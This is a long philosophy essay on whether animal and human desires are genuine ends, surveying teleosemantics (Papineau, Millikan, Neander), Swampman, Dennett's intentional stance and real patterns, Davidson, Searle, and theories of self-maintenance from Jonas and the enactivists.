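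The principle that actions based on true beliefs satisfy desires is not enough on its own to determine what someone believes and desires. Papineau compares relying on it alone to solving one equation with two unknowns. When Nora opens the fridge, someone could claim that she wants shoes and believes there are shoes inside. The principle would hold just as well, since if there were shoes in the fridge, opening it would get her some. The history of selection for hunger rules this reading out, because hunger did not persist by getting people shoes.

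Papineau considers two other ways of identifying what a desire is for. Bertrand Russell thought that a desire is for whatever makes it go away. But eating salted peanuts can make people want more of them, and people sometimes stop wanting a thing because they can't get it. On a view inspired by Dretske, a desire is for whatever reinforces the behaviour it produced. Papineau answers that he has often satisfied a desire for chocolate by going to the corner shop, and has never come to want to visit the shop for its own sake. The example shows that people can get what they want without coming to want the means for its own sake, though it is less clear that nothing about his behaviour was reinforced.

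Nora's trip also depends on beliefs about where the fridge is and whether she can open it. Papineau would work out the truth conditions of all her beliefs together, as one solves simultaneous equations, so that an action succeeds whenever all the beliefs behind it are true. But success also requires things about which she may have no beliefs, such as normal gravity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear how to amend the theory to account for this.

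### From eating to nutrition to fitness

Hunger moved the limbs of Nora's ancestors, put food in their mouths and nutrients in their blood, and helped them survive and have children. Selection favoured hunger for all these effects. If its satisfaction condition were surviving and having children, someone who enjoyed an excellent dinner but never had children would not have got what she wanted.

In *Is Representation Rife?*, Papineau answers with Neander's idea about how to tell which organ has failed. The heart and lungs together get oxygen to the muscles. If the muscles don't get any, the heart may have failed while the lungs are working perfectly. But if the blood leaving the lungs has no oxygen in it, the lungs have failed to do their own job. Similarly, a couple can fail to conceive when nothing is wrong with their desire for sex, so that desire is for sex and not for conception. By the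 same reasoning, Nora's hunger is for eating, even if her stomach then fails to digest the food.

Papineau also explains why selection gave people such modest goals. Their ancestors could not have worked out the best way to reproduce in every situation, but they could work out how to get food, warmth and sex, which usually helped them reproduce.

The test seems to work for nutrition and fitness, which come after eating, but it causes trouble for the effects that come before. If Nora's fridge is empty, she doesn't eat, but the fault is in her belief, not her hunger. By the test that separated the lungs from the heart, getting food is the joint work of the desire and the belief, and the desire's own job is only something like making her act on her beliefs about food. This description assumes that her beliefs are about food, but the theory was meant to explain what makes both states about food.

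A defender could reply that hunger makes Nora walk to the fridge one day, pick an apple another day and order a pizza on a third. Eating is the first useful effect that all her successes have in common. Stopping there is better because it doesn't require deciding which part of her failed. It also resembles the older test of plasticity. Selection adds a reason to choose eating over a useless effect that also occurs every time, such as a movement of the jaw muscles.

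In 1993 Papineau had used a different test, on which a desire is for the result that people would pursue whether or not they believed it would lead to anything further. People go on wanting chocolate after they learn that eating more of it won't help them pass on their genes, so chocolate is what they want. This test gives the right answer, but it relies on what people would do now to decide between the candidates that selection provides.

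It is harder to say whether the rats wanted their pellets for the taste or the nourishment. The pellets had always provided both, and on Papineau's theory the answer depends on which one reinforced the pressing.

### Desires that selection never favoured

People also want things that nobody has ever had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. None of his ancestors did this, and he hasn't learned from experience that it is rewarding. The encyclopedia also gives the examples of the desire to commit suicide, which can't have spread by helping anyone to reproduce, and the desire for sunny weather, which doesn't cause it.

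Papineau could reply that John built his desire out of concepts he already had. John has used the concepts of burying, phones and trees in many beliefs and desires that guided him successfully, and this history may fix what they stand for. When he combines them in a new way, they give his desire a new satisfaction condition. According to the encyclopedia, this reply would need more detail to be fully convincing.

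Millikan's theory of derived functions helps explain how something new can have a function. A chameleon's colour system has the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on. If a chameleon settles on a branch whose shade of brown no chameleon has matched before, its new colour has the function of matching that branch. Similarly, the direction and length of a bee's dance show other bees where to find nectar. A dance can indicate a place that no earlier dance did, because it follows a rule that has long helped bees to feed.

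This works less well for a desire for good weather. A farmer's concept of sunshine may get its content from beliefs on which he acts, as when he cuts his hay because he expects a dry week. He can then use that concept in wanting sunshine. But it doesn't follow that his desire has the function of producing sunshine, and it may have no function at all. The same goes for Nora's wish that it had not rained yesterday.

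If the reply works, only basic desires such as hunger are desires for what they were selected to produce, and the content of other desires depends on functions elsewhere in the mind. The presupposition argument survives, since it requires only that some desires be directed at ends. But its defenders can't claim on this basis that a person always wants what her desire was selected to produce.

### States that describe and direct

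A frog seems to have no separate states for what it believes and what it wants. Papineau cites physiological research suggesting that one channel of information guides a frog's snapping, another guides it round obstacles and a third makes it jump away from looming threats. Damage to its visual system can remove one of these abilities and leave the others intact. The signal that makes it snap at prey never does anything else.

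Millikan calls a state that both describes how things are and directs the animal to respond a pushmi-pullyu representation, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. The frog's signal would mean both that there is food over there and that the frog is to snap at it. Millikan (2002), in *A theory of representation to complement TEC*, holds that the most primitive representations are of this kind, and that even they are mostly about distant things.

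People have such states too. A parent who says "we don't eat peas with our fingers" is both describing a custom and telling a child to follow it. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-pullyu Representations*, thinks human intentions are probably another example. Someone who intends to leave at noon will tend to do so, and can plan the rest of her day on the assumption that she will have left.

If Millikan is right, an animal can have a state that directs it to an end without having a desire separate from its beliefs. This helps the reply based on animal behaviour. We couldn't tell from persistence and plasticity whether a frog that catches a pellet has succeeded, but we can tell from a signal that directs it to catch food, even though the frog may not want anything.

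In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga objects that the main assumptions of teleosemantics would make every representation both descriptive and directive. The label "pushmi-pullyu" would then not pick out anything special about frogs, and beliefs would be hard to distinguish from desires. Papineau could answer that the frog's signal can count as an instruction because it always prompts the same behaviour, whereas Nora's belief about the fridge prompts different behaviour depending on what she wants.

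### The kimu

Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to show that teleosemantics can assign the wrong content to desires. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave one of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. Kimu with the mutation enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. The mutation spreads only because the climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn.

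It seems obvious that the kimu climb because they want to see something red. On Millikan's theory, however, the brain state represents that a place is free of snorf, because approaching it was useful when no snorf were there. Pietroski objects that a kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one. If someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly approach it.

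Millikan accepts that the state represents fewer snorf in that direction. She points out that a property needn't cause a state for the state to represent it. A tortoise can presumably represent food, for example, even though nobody can see that something is nutritious. Carolyn Price adds that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. She may be right, but many people do climb hills to see the sunrise. On Neander's theory, the kimu represent red because their visual systems were selected to respond to it.

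Papineau thinks Pietroski's description leads us to imagine more than the story contains. If the kimu's vision also helped them to find apples or avoid blood, their state would have to correspond to redness for all these activities to succeed, and he would agree that it represented red. But if the state only ever gets the kimu away from snorf, he sees nothing odd in saying that it represents the absence of snorf.

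The flag is rather like the tests that experimenters gave to rats, and it supports Pietroski's view of what the kimu want. Papineau's own account of hunger also gives this view some support. He says hunger is for eating, although eating was useful only because it led to nourishment. If the kimu have desires, he could likewise say they go uphill from a desire to see red, although seeing red was useful only because there were no snorf where they saw it. Avoiding snorf would then be a further function of the desire, but not what the kimu wanted.

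### Swampman

Donald Davidson imagined that a freak accident in a swamp produces an exact physical replica of him. The replica, called Swampman, has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If functions depend on past selection, nothing in his body has a function and none of his brain states is about anything. On this view, he doesn't want food even if he walks to the kitchen, goes round a chair in his way and opens the fridge.

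Most people find it very hard to believe that a Swampman would have no desires. Millikan and Neander reply that they are mistaken. In real life, anything as intricately organised as a human body is a product of selection or design, so people get used to assuming that its parts have functions, and they wrongly assume the same about a Swampman. Perhaps a Swampman with desires is impossible even though people can imagine one. Before chemists discovered what water is, people could imagine water that wasn't H2O, but there could never have been any.

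Papineau allows that a Swampman could have desires. He claims only that desires in the actual world consist in facts about selection, and he admits that the theory would be false if a Swampman ever turned up. He compares desires to watches. Every real watch had a maker, and anyone who wants to understand how a watch works has to consider what its maker intended, even though one could insist that an accidental duplicate of a watch would also be a watch.

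The comparison explains why biologists should study the history of brains, but it doesn't answer the objection. Peter Schulte argues that admitting that a Swampman with desires is even possible conflicts with the aim of explaining what desires are. If Swampman could want food without any history of selection, it is hard to see why Nora's wanting food should consist in such a history. The first reply is more consistent, but anyone who accepts it must say that Swampman has no desire to eat, even when he goes round a chair to get to the fridge.

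Consciousness raises a further difficulty. If Swampman has the same sensations as Davidson, a ripe tomato presumably looks red to him, and this seems to be an intentional state. Teleosemanticists have to deny either that he has sensations or that having them requires intentional states.

Swampman might not lack desires for long, since Papineau thinks that learning can also create functions. After eating a few meals and learning from them, he would presumably have some desires. But nobody who watched his first meal and his tenth would see any difference that looked like the beginning of desire. Some philosophers avoid the problem by using an account of function that doesn't depend on past selection.

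### Burge's objection and Shea's theory

Tyler Burge thinks that teleosemantics applies to too many things. He holds that we should attribute representations to an organism only if doing so helps give a distinctively psychological explanation of what it does. Millikan's theory arguably implies that all living things have representations. In *E. coli*, for example, phosphate attached to the protein CheY would carry a message from the cell's receptors to its flagella, roughly that conditions aren't getting better. Burge would answer that biologists can explain why the cell tumbles without mentioning messages, much as DiFrisco and Gawne said that biologists can explain healing without mentioning goals.

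Some teleosemanticists accept that bacteria represent things and argue that saying so has explanatory value. Others add a requirement. Schulte adopts one from Burge, who thinks that representation begins with perceptual constancy. An animal has size constancy, for example, if it sees an object as staying the same size even as the object moves away and its image on the retina shrinks. Patrick Butlin requires instead that one process produce the animal's behaviour and another fit that behaviour to circumstances.

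In a 2018 book, Nicholas Shea offered a theory slightly less liberal than Millikan's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks representing systems have three features. First, they produce some outcome robustly, in response to different inputs and in different conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet this condition, but one that also closes them when the light changes just about does. Second, something has stabilised the production of this outcome, whether natural selection, learning or its contribution to the system's own survival. Third, parts of the system correspond to things around it in ways that the system can use. A part may vary with something outside, or the relations between several parts may mirror relations between things in the world, as they do on a map.

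The first two requirements add a history to the older tests for goal-directed behaviour. A thermostat wired backwards robustly makes a room too hot, but nothing stabilised that outcome, so overheating the room isn't its function. Shea also allows functions that come from a designer, which explains why the thermostat has failed. On Shea's theory, Swampman would acquire functions fairly soon, once his eating had helped to keep him alive.

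Critics say that Shea's requirements are still too weak, or that the line he draws makes no important difference to explanation. He may also face the problem of the crow and the infected fly, since he determines content in much the same way as Millikan and Papineau. Where representation begins matters less for the presupposition argument. If Burge is right that bacteria represent nothing, their parts still have selected functions, so some organisms without representations would have ends of this kind.

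### Whether a selected function is a genuine end

A critic could accept all this history and still deny that it contains any ends. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, defends natural functions but first sets out the case against them. The Moon raises tides whether or not anyone observes it, and its gravity explains the tides while its magnetic field does not. Yet nobody thinks the Moon's gravity is literally for raising tides. An effect can therefore matter to an explanation without being a purpose.

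Teleosemanticists have a good answer to that example. Hearts are there because earlier hearts pumped blood, whereas the Moon's presence doesn't depend on earlier moons having raised tides. Selection connects a thing's effect with its presence, which is much closer to what people mean when they say that hearts are there in order to pump.

Bauer's critic has a better argument, which concerns success and failure. William James wrote that people discussing evolution treat survival as something that ought to happen, when it is only "an hypothesis made by an onlooker about the future". An animal's organs do not aim at it. Some lineages die out and others don't, but no standard in nature requires them to last. If so, calling a damaged pineal gland a failure would be projection after all.

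James is right that nothing in nature makes it true that animals ought to survive, but Neander's definition doesn't require that they ought to. On her definition, a gland has failed if it doesn't do what earlier glands did, where their doing it explains why such glands exist. This is a fact about the gland even if nobody cares whether it works. Millikan goes further, holding that genes, smiles, tools and intentions all have purposes in exactly the same sense, because the purpose of each is to do what it was selected for. Bauer replies that the critic can call "selection" a metaphor too, since nobody does the selecting in natural selection.

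Papineau doesn't need to win this argument. He writes that readers who dislike his talk of purposes can replace it with talk of selection mechanisms without changing his theory of desire. If his theory is right, it is still a fact after that replacement that eating would satisfy Nora's hunger, and she still goes to the fridge for the sake of eating. She has this end whether or not anybody describes her as having it, which is all that a genuine end requires. The critic doubts that her hunger is *for* eating as a heart is for pumping. Even if the critic is right, Nora still has her own end of eating and lacks only the second end Millikan would find, the biological purpose of her hunger.

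Selected functions are not irreducible, since the theory is meant to explain them by inheritance, learning and differences in survival. If the theory succeeds, Feser is wrong to think that anyone who denies irreducible teleology must deny that there are minds. The Swampman thought experiment is the main reason to doubt that it succeeds, but doubts about this reduction don't rule out others.

A selected function also need not be good for whoever has it. Papineau suggests that natural selection may have disposed people to believe, even against the evidence, that they won't be hurt in battle, so that they don't flinch. His character Cuthbert Coward wants above all to avoid being scratched. If someone persuades Cuthbert that he is safe, he may join the fight and be wounded. His belief will then have done one of the things selection favoured it for, even though it frustrated his strongest desire.

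## Mental content explained by interpretation

According to teleosemantics, what a rat wants depends on its history. Another family of theories makes it depend on which wants someone could attribute to the rat to make sense of its behaviour. These theories seem to offer projectivism its best support. If wanting food is just being interpretable in a certain way, perhaps the observer supplies the rat's desire, and people's desires have the same source.

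### Predicting a rat from the intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett built the best-known theory of this kind on three methods of prediction. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls them stances. Someone who takes the physical stance toward an alarm clock predicts what it will do from its materials and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that it will do what its makers designed it to do, so she expects it to ring at seven without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If somebody has filled it with liquid helium, she had better go back to physics. The intentional stance has four steps:

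1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe. As a rule, this is every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available to it.
3. Work out what it ought to want, starting with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain.
4. Predict that it will act so as to get what it wants, given what it believes.

Suppose a rat has not eaten since yesterday and has found pellets in the same dish every morning this week. It ought to want food and to believe that there is some in the dish, so it will cross the box to get it. If the experimenter lays a board across its path, it will go round. If she emptied the dish while the rat was elsewhere, it will cross anyway, because it has no reason to expect an empty dish. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) gives a similar example of a mouse that can see a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another.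 Everyone can predict which way the mouse will go, including psychologists who would not attribute beliefs to it in print. Such predictions require no knowledge of the animal's brain, though they don't specify details such as which paw it will move first.

Predicting an animal's behaviour by assuming that it is rational sometimes fails. A rational chick would have learned to walk away from a food cup that retreated when the chick approached, but most of Hershberger's chicks did not. A rat that has eaten its fill ought to stop working for food, yet rats often go on pressing a lever. Dennett expects such failures, since no animal is perfectly rational. He claims that the method works far better than chance, and often when no other method is practical.

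### What it takes to have a desire

Dennett thinks that anything whose behaviour someone could reliably predict from the intentional stance *really* has beliefs and desires. If the rat's behaviour can be predicted this way, he thinks there is no further question about whether it has them.

One objection to this view is that it would give everything beliefs and desires. A lectern stays where it is, just as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there. Dennett replies that the intentional stance does not help anyone predict what the lectern will do, because they already knew it would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

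Dennett is more willing to credit thermostats with beliefs. A thermostat has a state that we could call a belief that the room is too cold, though it has little to do with rooms or cold, because the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose an engineer gave it eyes for spotting shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel. With each addition it would suit fewer other jobs, and it would make more sense to say that it had beliefs about heat. Dennett sees no point in this process at which real belief begins. A rat sees, smells, remembers and can do many different things about food, so it is much further along than an ordinary thermostat.

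In 1971 Dennett wrote that whether something counts as an intentional system depends on the strategies of the person who wants to predict its behaviour, which sounds like projection. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* mentions that critics have often attacked the idea that intentionality is rooted in an optional stance. By 1981 Dennett wanted to discourage reading him as a projectionist. He says that people are free to adopt the stance or not, but that how well it works is "perfectly objective".

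Robert Nozick tested this with imaginary Martians who know enough physics to predict everything on Wall Street particle by particle. They don't need to attribute beliefs to anyone, which might suggest that people have beliefs only for observers less clever than Martians. Dennett answers that the Martians would miss a pattern. They can predict exactly how a broker's fingers will move when he orders 500 shares, but he or another broker could have placed the same order with quite different movements and had the same effect on the market. Similarly, the Martians could predict every step a rat takes to a dish without noticing that it would have got there from any corner of the box. They could find this out by calculating what would happen from the other corners, but then they would have discovered the pattern that the watcher already knew about.

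### Whether human thoughts borrow their meaning

A shopping list is about milk only because a shopper uses it that way. Many philosophers think the shopper's thoughts are about milk without getting their meaning from anything else. Dennett (1988) rejects this view in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* and thinks it is what divides him from his critics. *natural teleology and logic* quotes his name for it, "the doctrine of original intentionality".

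His example is a vending machine that takes American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a state that one could say means "this is a quarter". A certain Panamanian coin produces the same state, which in the United States is a mistake. If someone moves the machine to Panama to collect the local coins, the state comes to mean that a Panamanian coin has dropped in, and American quarters now cause the mistakes, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

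Dennett thinks that people are in much the same position, except that natural selection designed them. In *Intentionality: Natural and Artificial*, Colin Allen (2001) summarises the argument as roughly that nobody can say what a mental state is about without knowing its evolutionary function.

The comparison is only partly convincing. The machine's owners had thoughts about coins before they installed it, and its state gets its meaning from those thoughts. Natural selection had no thoughts about food, so hunger can't have got its meaning that way. Dennett describes natural selection from the intentional stance, as if it had reasons for its designs. If those reasons existed only because people interpreted selection as having them, his view would be circular, since people's thoughts would depend on the same reasons. But if he means only that the history of selection explains what hunger is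 about, he largely agrees with the teleosemanticists. Human intentionality would then be derived from selection rather than from an observer.

### The interpreter's own desires

Dennett seems to face a version of the regress of projectors. If Nora wants tea only because somebody interprets her as wanting it, the interpreter must have beliefs and desires, and then somebody has to interpret him.

On Dennett's theory, a creature with desires has to be predictable from the intentional stance, but nobody has to predict it. Sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. Likewise, a rat on an uninhabited island may be predictable from this stance even though nobody is there to take it. An interpreter has desires because it too is predictable in this way, so no second interpreter is necessary.

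Dennett also points out that interpreters can't avoid taking the intentional stance toward themselves. His Martians observe, theorise and make bets, so they must think of themselves as having beliefs and desires. This alone would not stop the regress, since an idea can be unavoidable and still false. He also needs to claim that the patterns in intelligent creatures' behaviour exist "whether or not we care to see them".

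### Patterns nobody has noticed

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses a picture to explain what it means for a pattern to exist unnoticed. The picture has ten rows of ninety dots, and each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which makes five black squares. A computer then changes some of the dots at random. Someone can send the picture dot by dot, which takes 900 bits, or send the rule for the squares and a list of exceptions. Dennett says there is a real pattern if some description is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

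Ten bits are enough to identify any one of the 900 dots. If 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, listing the nine exceptions takes 90 bits, and even if the rule takes another 100, the whole message is under 200 bits. If 10 per cent are wrong, listing them takes 900 bits and saves nothing. But a code that exploits the rarity of errors could record them in about 420 bits. Someone who knew only the first method would wrongly conclude that there was no pattern. If each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, no code will shorten the message on average, and the squares are gone. Geometry Matters gives a similar example with six checkerboard images of 65 kilobytes each. The cleanest compressed to 1 kilobyte, the next four to 19, 30, 46 and 58, and the noisiest did not compress.

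One can do the same with the rat. Suppose an experimenter moves the dish among the four corners of a box from trial to trial and already has a list of its positions. Recording which corner the rat went to takes two bits a trial, or 200 bits for 100 trials. She could instead write that the rat went to the dish, with five exceptions. Each exception takes seven bits for the trial number and two for the corner, so the record takes 45 bits plus a short sentence. The saving depends on what the rat did, and would be just as large if a camera had recorded the trials and nobody had watched the film.

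This shows that the rat's behaviour has a real pattern, but not that the rat wants anything. We can say "the rat went to the dish" without mentioning desire, and a ball that always rolls to the bottom of a bowl has a real pattern too. Talk of desire becomes useful when the record includes more kinds of behaviour, such as pressing levers, pulling chains and refusing pellets that have made the rat ill. If "it does what has brought food it likes" describes all of these more briefly than separate rules would, then by Dennett's standard the desire is as real as the squares.

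He gives a more elaborate example from John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. Anyone can use this rule to calculate the future of the grid exactly. Yet some groups of cells travel across the grid, and one could in principle build a chess-playing computer out of them. William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing machine with a general-purpose computer inside it would take up about ten trillion cells. An observer who realised that such a large group of cells was playing chess could predict its next move by looking for a good one, without calculating the state of every cell. She would have discovered a pattern in how the cells behave, not a hidden ingredient, because the rule alone determines what every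 cell does.

### What the observer still supplies

Dennett does leave some choices between interpretations to the observer. He imagines that Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, and over the years they predict her behaviour equally well, but they make different mistakes, and each dismisses his own as noise. Brown might predict that she will kill herself when Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones was wrong about something important, but he may have made other correct predictions where Brown was wrong. Dennett thinks there might be no deeper fact about which of them had identified her real beliefs, and that the choice would then be "up to the observer".

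Davidson accepted that interpretations can differ, but he compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett objects that Brown's and Jones's interpretations lead to different predictions, which the two scales never do. If he is right, what a person wants may sometimes be indeterminate. But Brown and Jones have each found a pattern in Ella's behaviour, so neither has made up what he attributes to her. At most, Brown is projecting the assumption that his pattern is the only one.

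Observers can also make an animal's desires seem more definite than they are. Dennett imagines a customer who orders baked beans and is asked, "How many?" People often have to describe their desires more exactly than they feel them. An observer who says that a rat wants to eat a pellet distinguishes eating from tasting, and pellets from other food, but perhaps nothing in the rat corresponds to those distinctions. Allen thinks that experiments could correct for this. The word "squirrel" may suggest a relative of the rat, which means nothing to a dog, but someone who knew what dogs can tell apart could describe at greater length what the dog believes has run up the tree.

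Some attributions are wrong altogether. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) discusses an experiment in which physicists floated tiny nickel spheres on water in an alternating magnetic field. The spheres formed snakes that swam and picked up loose spheres, and a journalist wrote that one snake "acts hungry". Hungry animals generally lose interest in food as they fill up, but the snakes swam faster the more spheres they picked up, so someone who took the word "hungry" seriously would have made a false prediction.

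### Heyes on what experimenters can test

The journalist could reply that the snake is insatiable. Interpreters can nearly always save an attribution by adding another belief or desire, which is part of Heyes's complaint in *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology* (1987). Heyes grants that Dennett wants researchers to test their attributions. Dennett advises them to choose, among the attributions that fit the data, those that require simpler states of mind and portray the animal as rational. But he doesn't say clearly what counts as rational, so Heyes compares the assumption of rationality to a rubber axe.

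She also finds no workable rule for when to take the intentional stance. Dennett recommends it for whatever natural selection has designed well, but also tells researchers to prefer a mechanism if they can find one. Bees remove their dead from the hive because dead bees give off oleic acid. Natural selection produced this behaviour, so on Dennett's first piece of advice researchers should say that bees recognise corpses as a danger to health, and on his second they should mention only the acid.

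Allen thinks Heyes may be too harsh on Dennett, because Dennett has proposed specific experiments. The rats that kept pressing for food when full lend some support to both sides. Someone taking the intentional stance could say that these rats were irrational, or that they hadn't yet learned how little food is worth to them when full, and the stance gives no reason to prefer either explanation. But the second explanation is testable, and Balleine's experiments on incentive learning support it.

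Heyes also worries that words like "believe" make researchers forget how animals differ from people. She mentions old experiments in which people trying to make a pendulum were slow to see that they could use a pair of pliers as the weight, but saw it at once when the pliers were labelled "HEAVY OBJECT". She thinks the clumsy vocabulary of animal psychology may work in the same way, reminding researchers that a rodent, for example, has poor sight and a good sense of smell.

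### Davidson and Searle on the rat

Davidson also explained thought by interpretation, but he required much more of the thinker. According to Allen, Davidson argued in 1975 that a creature must have the concept of belief to have beliefs, and can't have that concept unless it can interpret speech. His reason was that believers must understand that they could be mistaken, and he thought they could learn this only by talking with others. Since he also held that nothing can have desires without beliefs, he would say that the rat doesn't want food, and that the watcher's remark is a convenient way to describe the movements of an animal that has no thoughts.

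It is hard to accept that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief, since people can have colds without having the concept of a cold. A believer can be mistaken, but an animal might notice and correct its mistakes without knowing what a mistake is. Allen passes on an anecdote about male vervet monkeys, each put in a cage with an infant. The males were less aggressive when they could see the infant's mother watching through clear glass than when she was behind a one-way mirror. The mothers later attacked males they had seen behaving badly. After a few such experiences, males in a cage with the mirror spent more time inspecting it than dealing with the infant. They seemed to suspect that somebody might be watching even when they could see nobody. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that an animal may not need language to doubt appearances.

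Even if Davidson is right, the presupposition argument still works for people who talk. The animal reply also still works, because it doesn't require the rat to have a desire. But Feser combines the two by arguing from human hunger to a rat's desire for food, and that step would fail.

The American philosopher John Searle held that functions depend on observers but intentionality does not. He argued that hearts pump blood whether or not anyone is watching, but that pumping is their function only because people value survival. If people cared most about glorifying God with thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump. But he thought that the desires of people and many animals are about things regardless of what anyone else thinks. Searle would therefore say that the rat really wants food, but that an observer who says the rat's hunger is *for* keeping it alive is adding her own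 values.

Searle's view therefore supports the presupposition argument and conflicts with teleosemantics. His claim about hearts is doubtful, since Neander's definition of function doesn't mention values. Selection didn't favour hearts for thumping, and it wouldn't have done so even if everyone had admired the noise. His claim about desires raises a different problem. He thought that a computer could converse like a person without understanding anything, and that its states would mean something only because its users gave them meaning. He said that brains are different because of their biochemistry. Allen complains that Searle doesn't say which biochemical properties matter or why. If the criterion is similarity to human brains, a rat easily meets it, but we can't tell how different a brain could be and still have desires.

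### Goals and the borders of a system

Some scientists have argued that even goal-directed behaviour, which need not involve desire, depends on an observer. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, notes that a goal-directed system gets from many initial states to one final state. A football, for example, may start anywhere in the stadium and end up in the goal. You can't tell from the final state where the ball began, so information about the initial state seems to have disappeared. But the laws of physics are reversible and never destroy information, so the information must have left the system.

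Samengo illustrates this with a demon that guards a small door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only from right to left. Suppose there are 100 molecules, each of which could start on either side. They all end up on the left, as if the gas wanted to shrink, and the 100 bits that specified where they started are now in the demon's memory. If an observer counts only the gas as the system, its entropy, or disorder, has fallen, and she can say that it had a goal. If she includes the demon, the entropy has stayed the same, and there is no goal. Samengo concludes that purposeful agents are mental constructs that observers make by drawing borders around systems.

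The example supports a weaker conclusion. Whether a town's population has grown may depend on where one draws its boundary, but once the boundary is fixed, the answer doesn't depend on any observer. Similarly, the gas would have ended up on the left even if nobody had thought of it as a system. Samengo's test is also very easy to pass. Hot coffee cools to room temperature from any starting point and its entropy falls, so by this test the coffee has a goal. Because so many systems pass, the observer's choice of system naturally seems to determine which goals are found. A rat's skin is a less arbitrary boundary than most, because the rat's body maintains it.

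Samengo also says that attributing goals is itself goal-directed behaviour. The observer must therefore have goals, which on this view requires that something observe the observer. Samengo suggests that the observer of the self must be in the same brain, but admits that she can't offer a finished account. Dennett can say that the observer's behaviour has a pattern whether or not anyone notices it, but Samengo can't, because she holds that there are no agents until an observer creates them.

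Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, compares simulated creatures that evolved to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 populations did this perfectly. In some of their brains signals ran only forwards, while in others some parts also affected each other. An observer would attribute the same goal to both kinds. Albantakis thinks this goal is only the observer's description, but that a system whose parts constrain one another could, if it were complex enough, have goals of its own whether or not anyone observed it. Her view relies on integrated information theory, which is controversial.

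In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, a paper about AI agents, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They doubt that the behaviour of a mouse in a maze could settle whether it wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. They also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and another program could not tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The program only failed to detect a difference, and they themselves say that absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence. Experimenters can test some of the questions about the mouse, for example by swapping the cheese for another piece, or by letting the mouse eat its fill of cheese and seeing whether it still works for bread.

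## Ends explained by self-maintenance or by causal powers

A rat's ends may depend on what the rat is now, rather than on what its ancestors did or how well anyone could interpret it. Some philosophers explain these ends by the fact that a rat has to keep rebuilding its body and will die if it stops eating. Others hold that anything with a causal power, whether a rat or an electron, is directed at whatever it has the power to produce.

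### Why food matters to a living thing

The philosopher Hans Jonas began with metabolism. A stone lasts by keeping the same matter, but a rat must keep replacing its matter with material from its food. EBSCO's *Mortality and Morality by Hans Jonas* describes an organism's material parts as "temporary contents". Jonas concluded that a living thing is not identical with the matter it consists of. He already held this view in the *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, where he also wrote of the organism's "overwhelming interest in its own life-process". In a passage quoted in *Hans Jonas’ Philosophy of the Organism* (2013), he complained that Martin Heidegger, his former teacher, had written about human care without tracing it to the body and its "concern about nourishment".

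A flame also keeps its shape while its matter changes, so there must be more to life than that. In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela suggested that living things are also autopoietic, or self-producing, because a cell's chemical reactions make the membrane that holds those reactions together. At first Varela denied that this involved any purpose, but he later changed his mind. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) argue that purposiveness belongs to organisms and comes with the process by which a living thing establishes its own identity. They note that since Kant people have usually treated it as something the observer adds.

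The philosopher Evan Thompson argues that a sugar molecule has the same structure whatever lives near it, but is food only for an organism that can use it. He and Varela helped found enactivism, which holds, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that minds arise through an organism's precarious activity of creating and sustaining itself.

Thompson's point implies that what counts as food depends on the organism, not on an observer. Sugar would keep a bacterium alive, and poison would kill it, even if nobody had studied either. So some things are good or bad for a bacterium, in the limited sense that they help or hinder its survival. Whether the bacterium has an end is a separate question, though Jonas tended to treat the two together. Villalobos and Ward, in *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science*, object that he credits every living thing with a rudimentary concern for itself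 and a desire for what helps it. They call this a problematic anthropomorphism. If they are right, Jonas has projected human traits onto other organisms, as critics of natural ends accuse everyone of doing.

The commentary *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT* replies that "anthropomorphism" is ambiguous and that the critics' own position is open to the same charge. That may be so, but it doesn't help Jonas. Another commentary, *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity*, points out that enactivists do try to justify their claims about purpose scientifically. This is a better reply, provided the justification doesn't depend on what concern feels like to a human.

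### Functions without a history

Organisational theories of function try to provide such a justification. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, explain the idea with the heart. The liver, lungs and veins could not keep going unless the heart pumped blood, and the heart could not keep going without them. On this view, pumping is the heart's function because the rest of the body depends on it. Nothing in the body depends on the heart's thumping noise, so we can distinguish the two effects without appealing to ancestors. The theory also implies that the heart should pump at a rate that suits what the animal is doing, since a running rat's muscles need more blood than a sleeping rat's.

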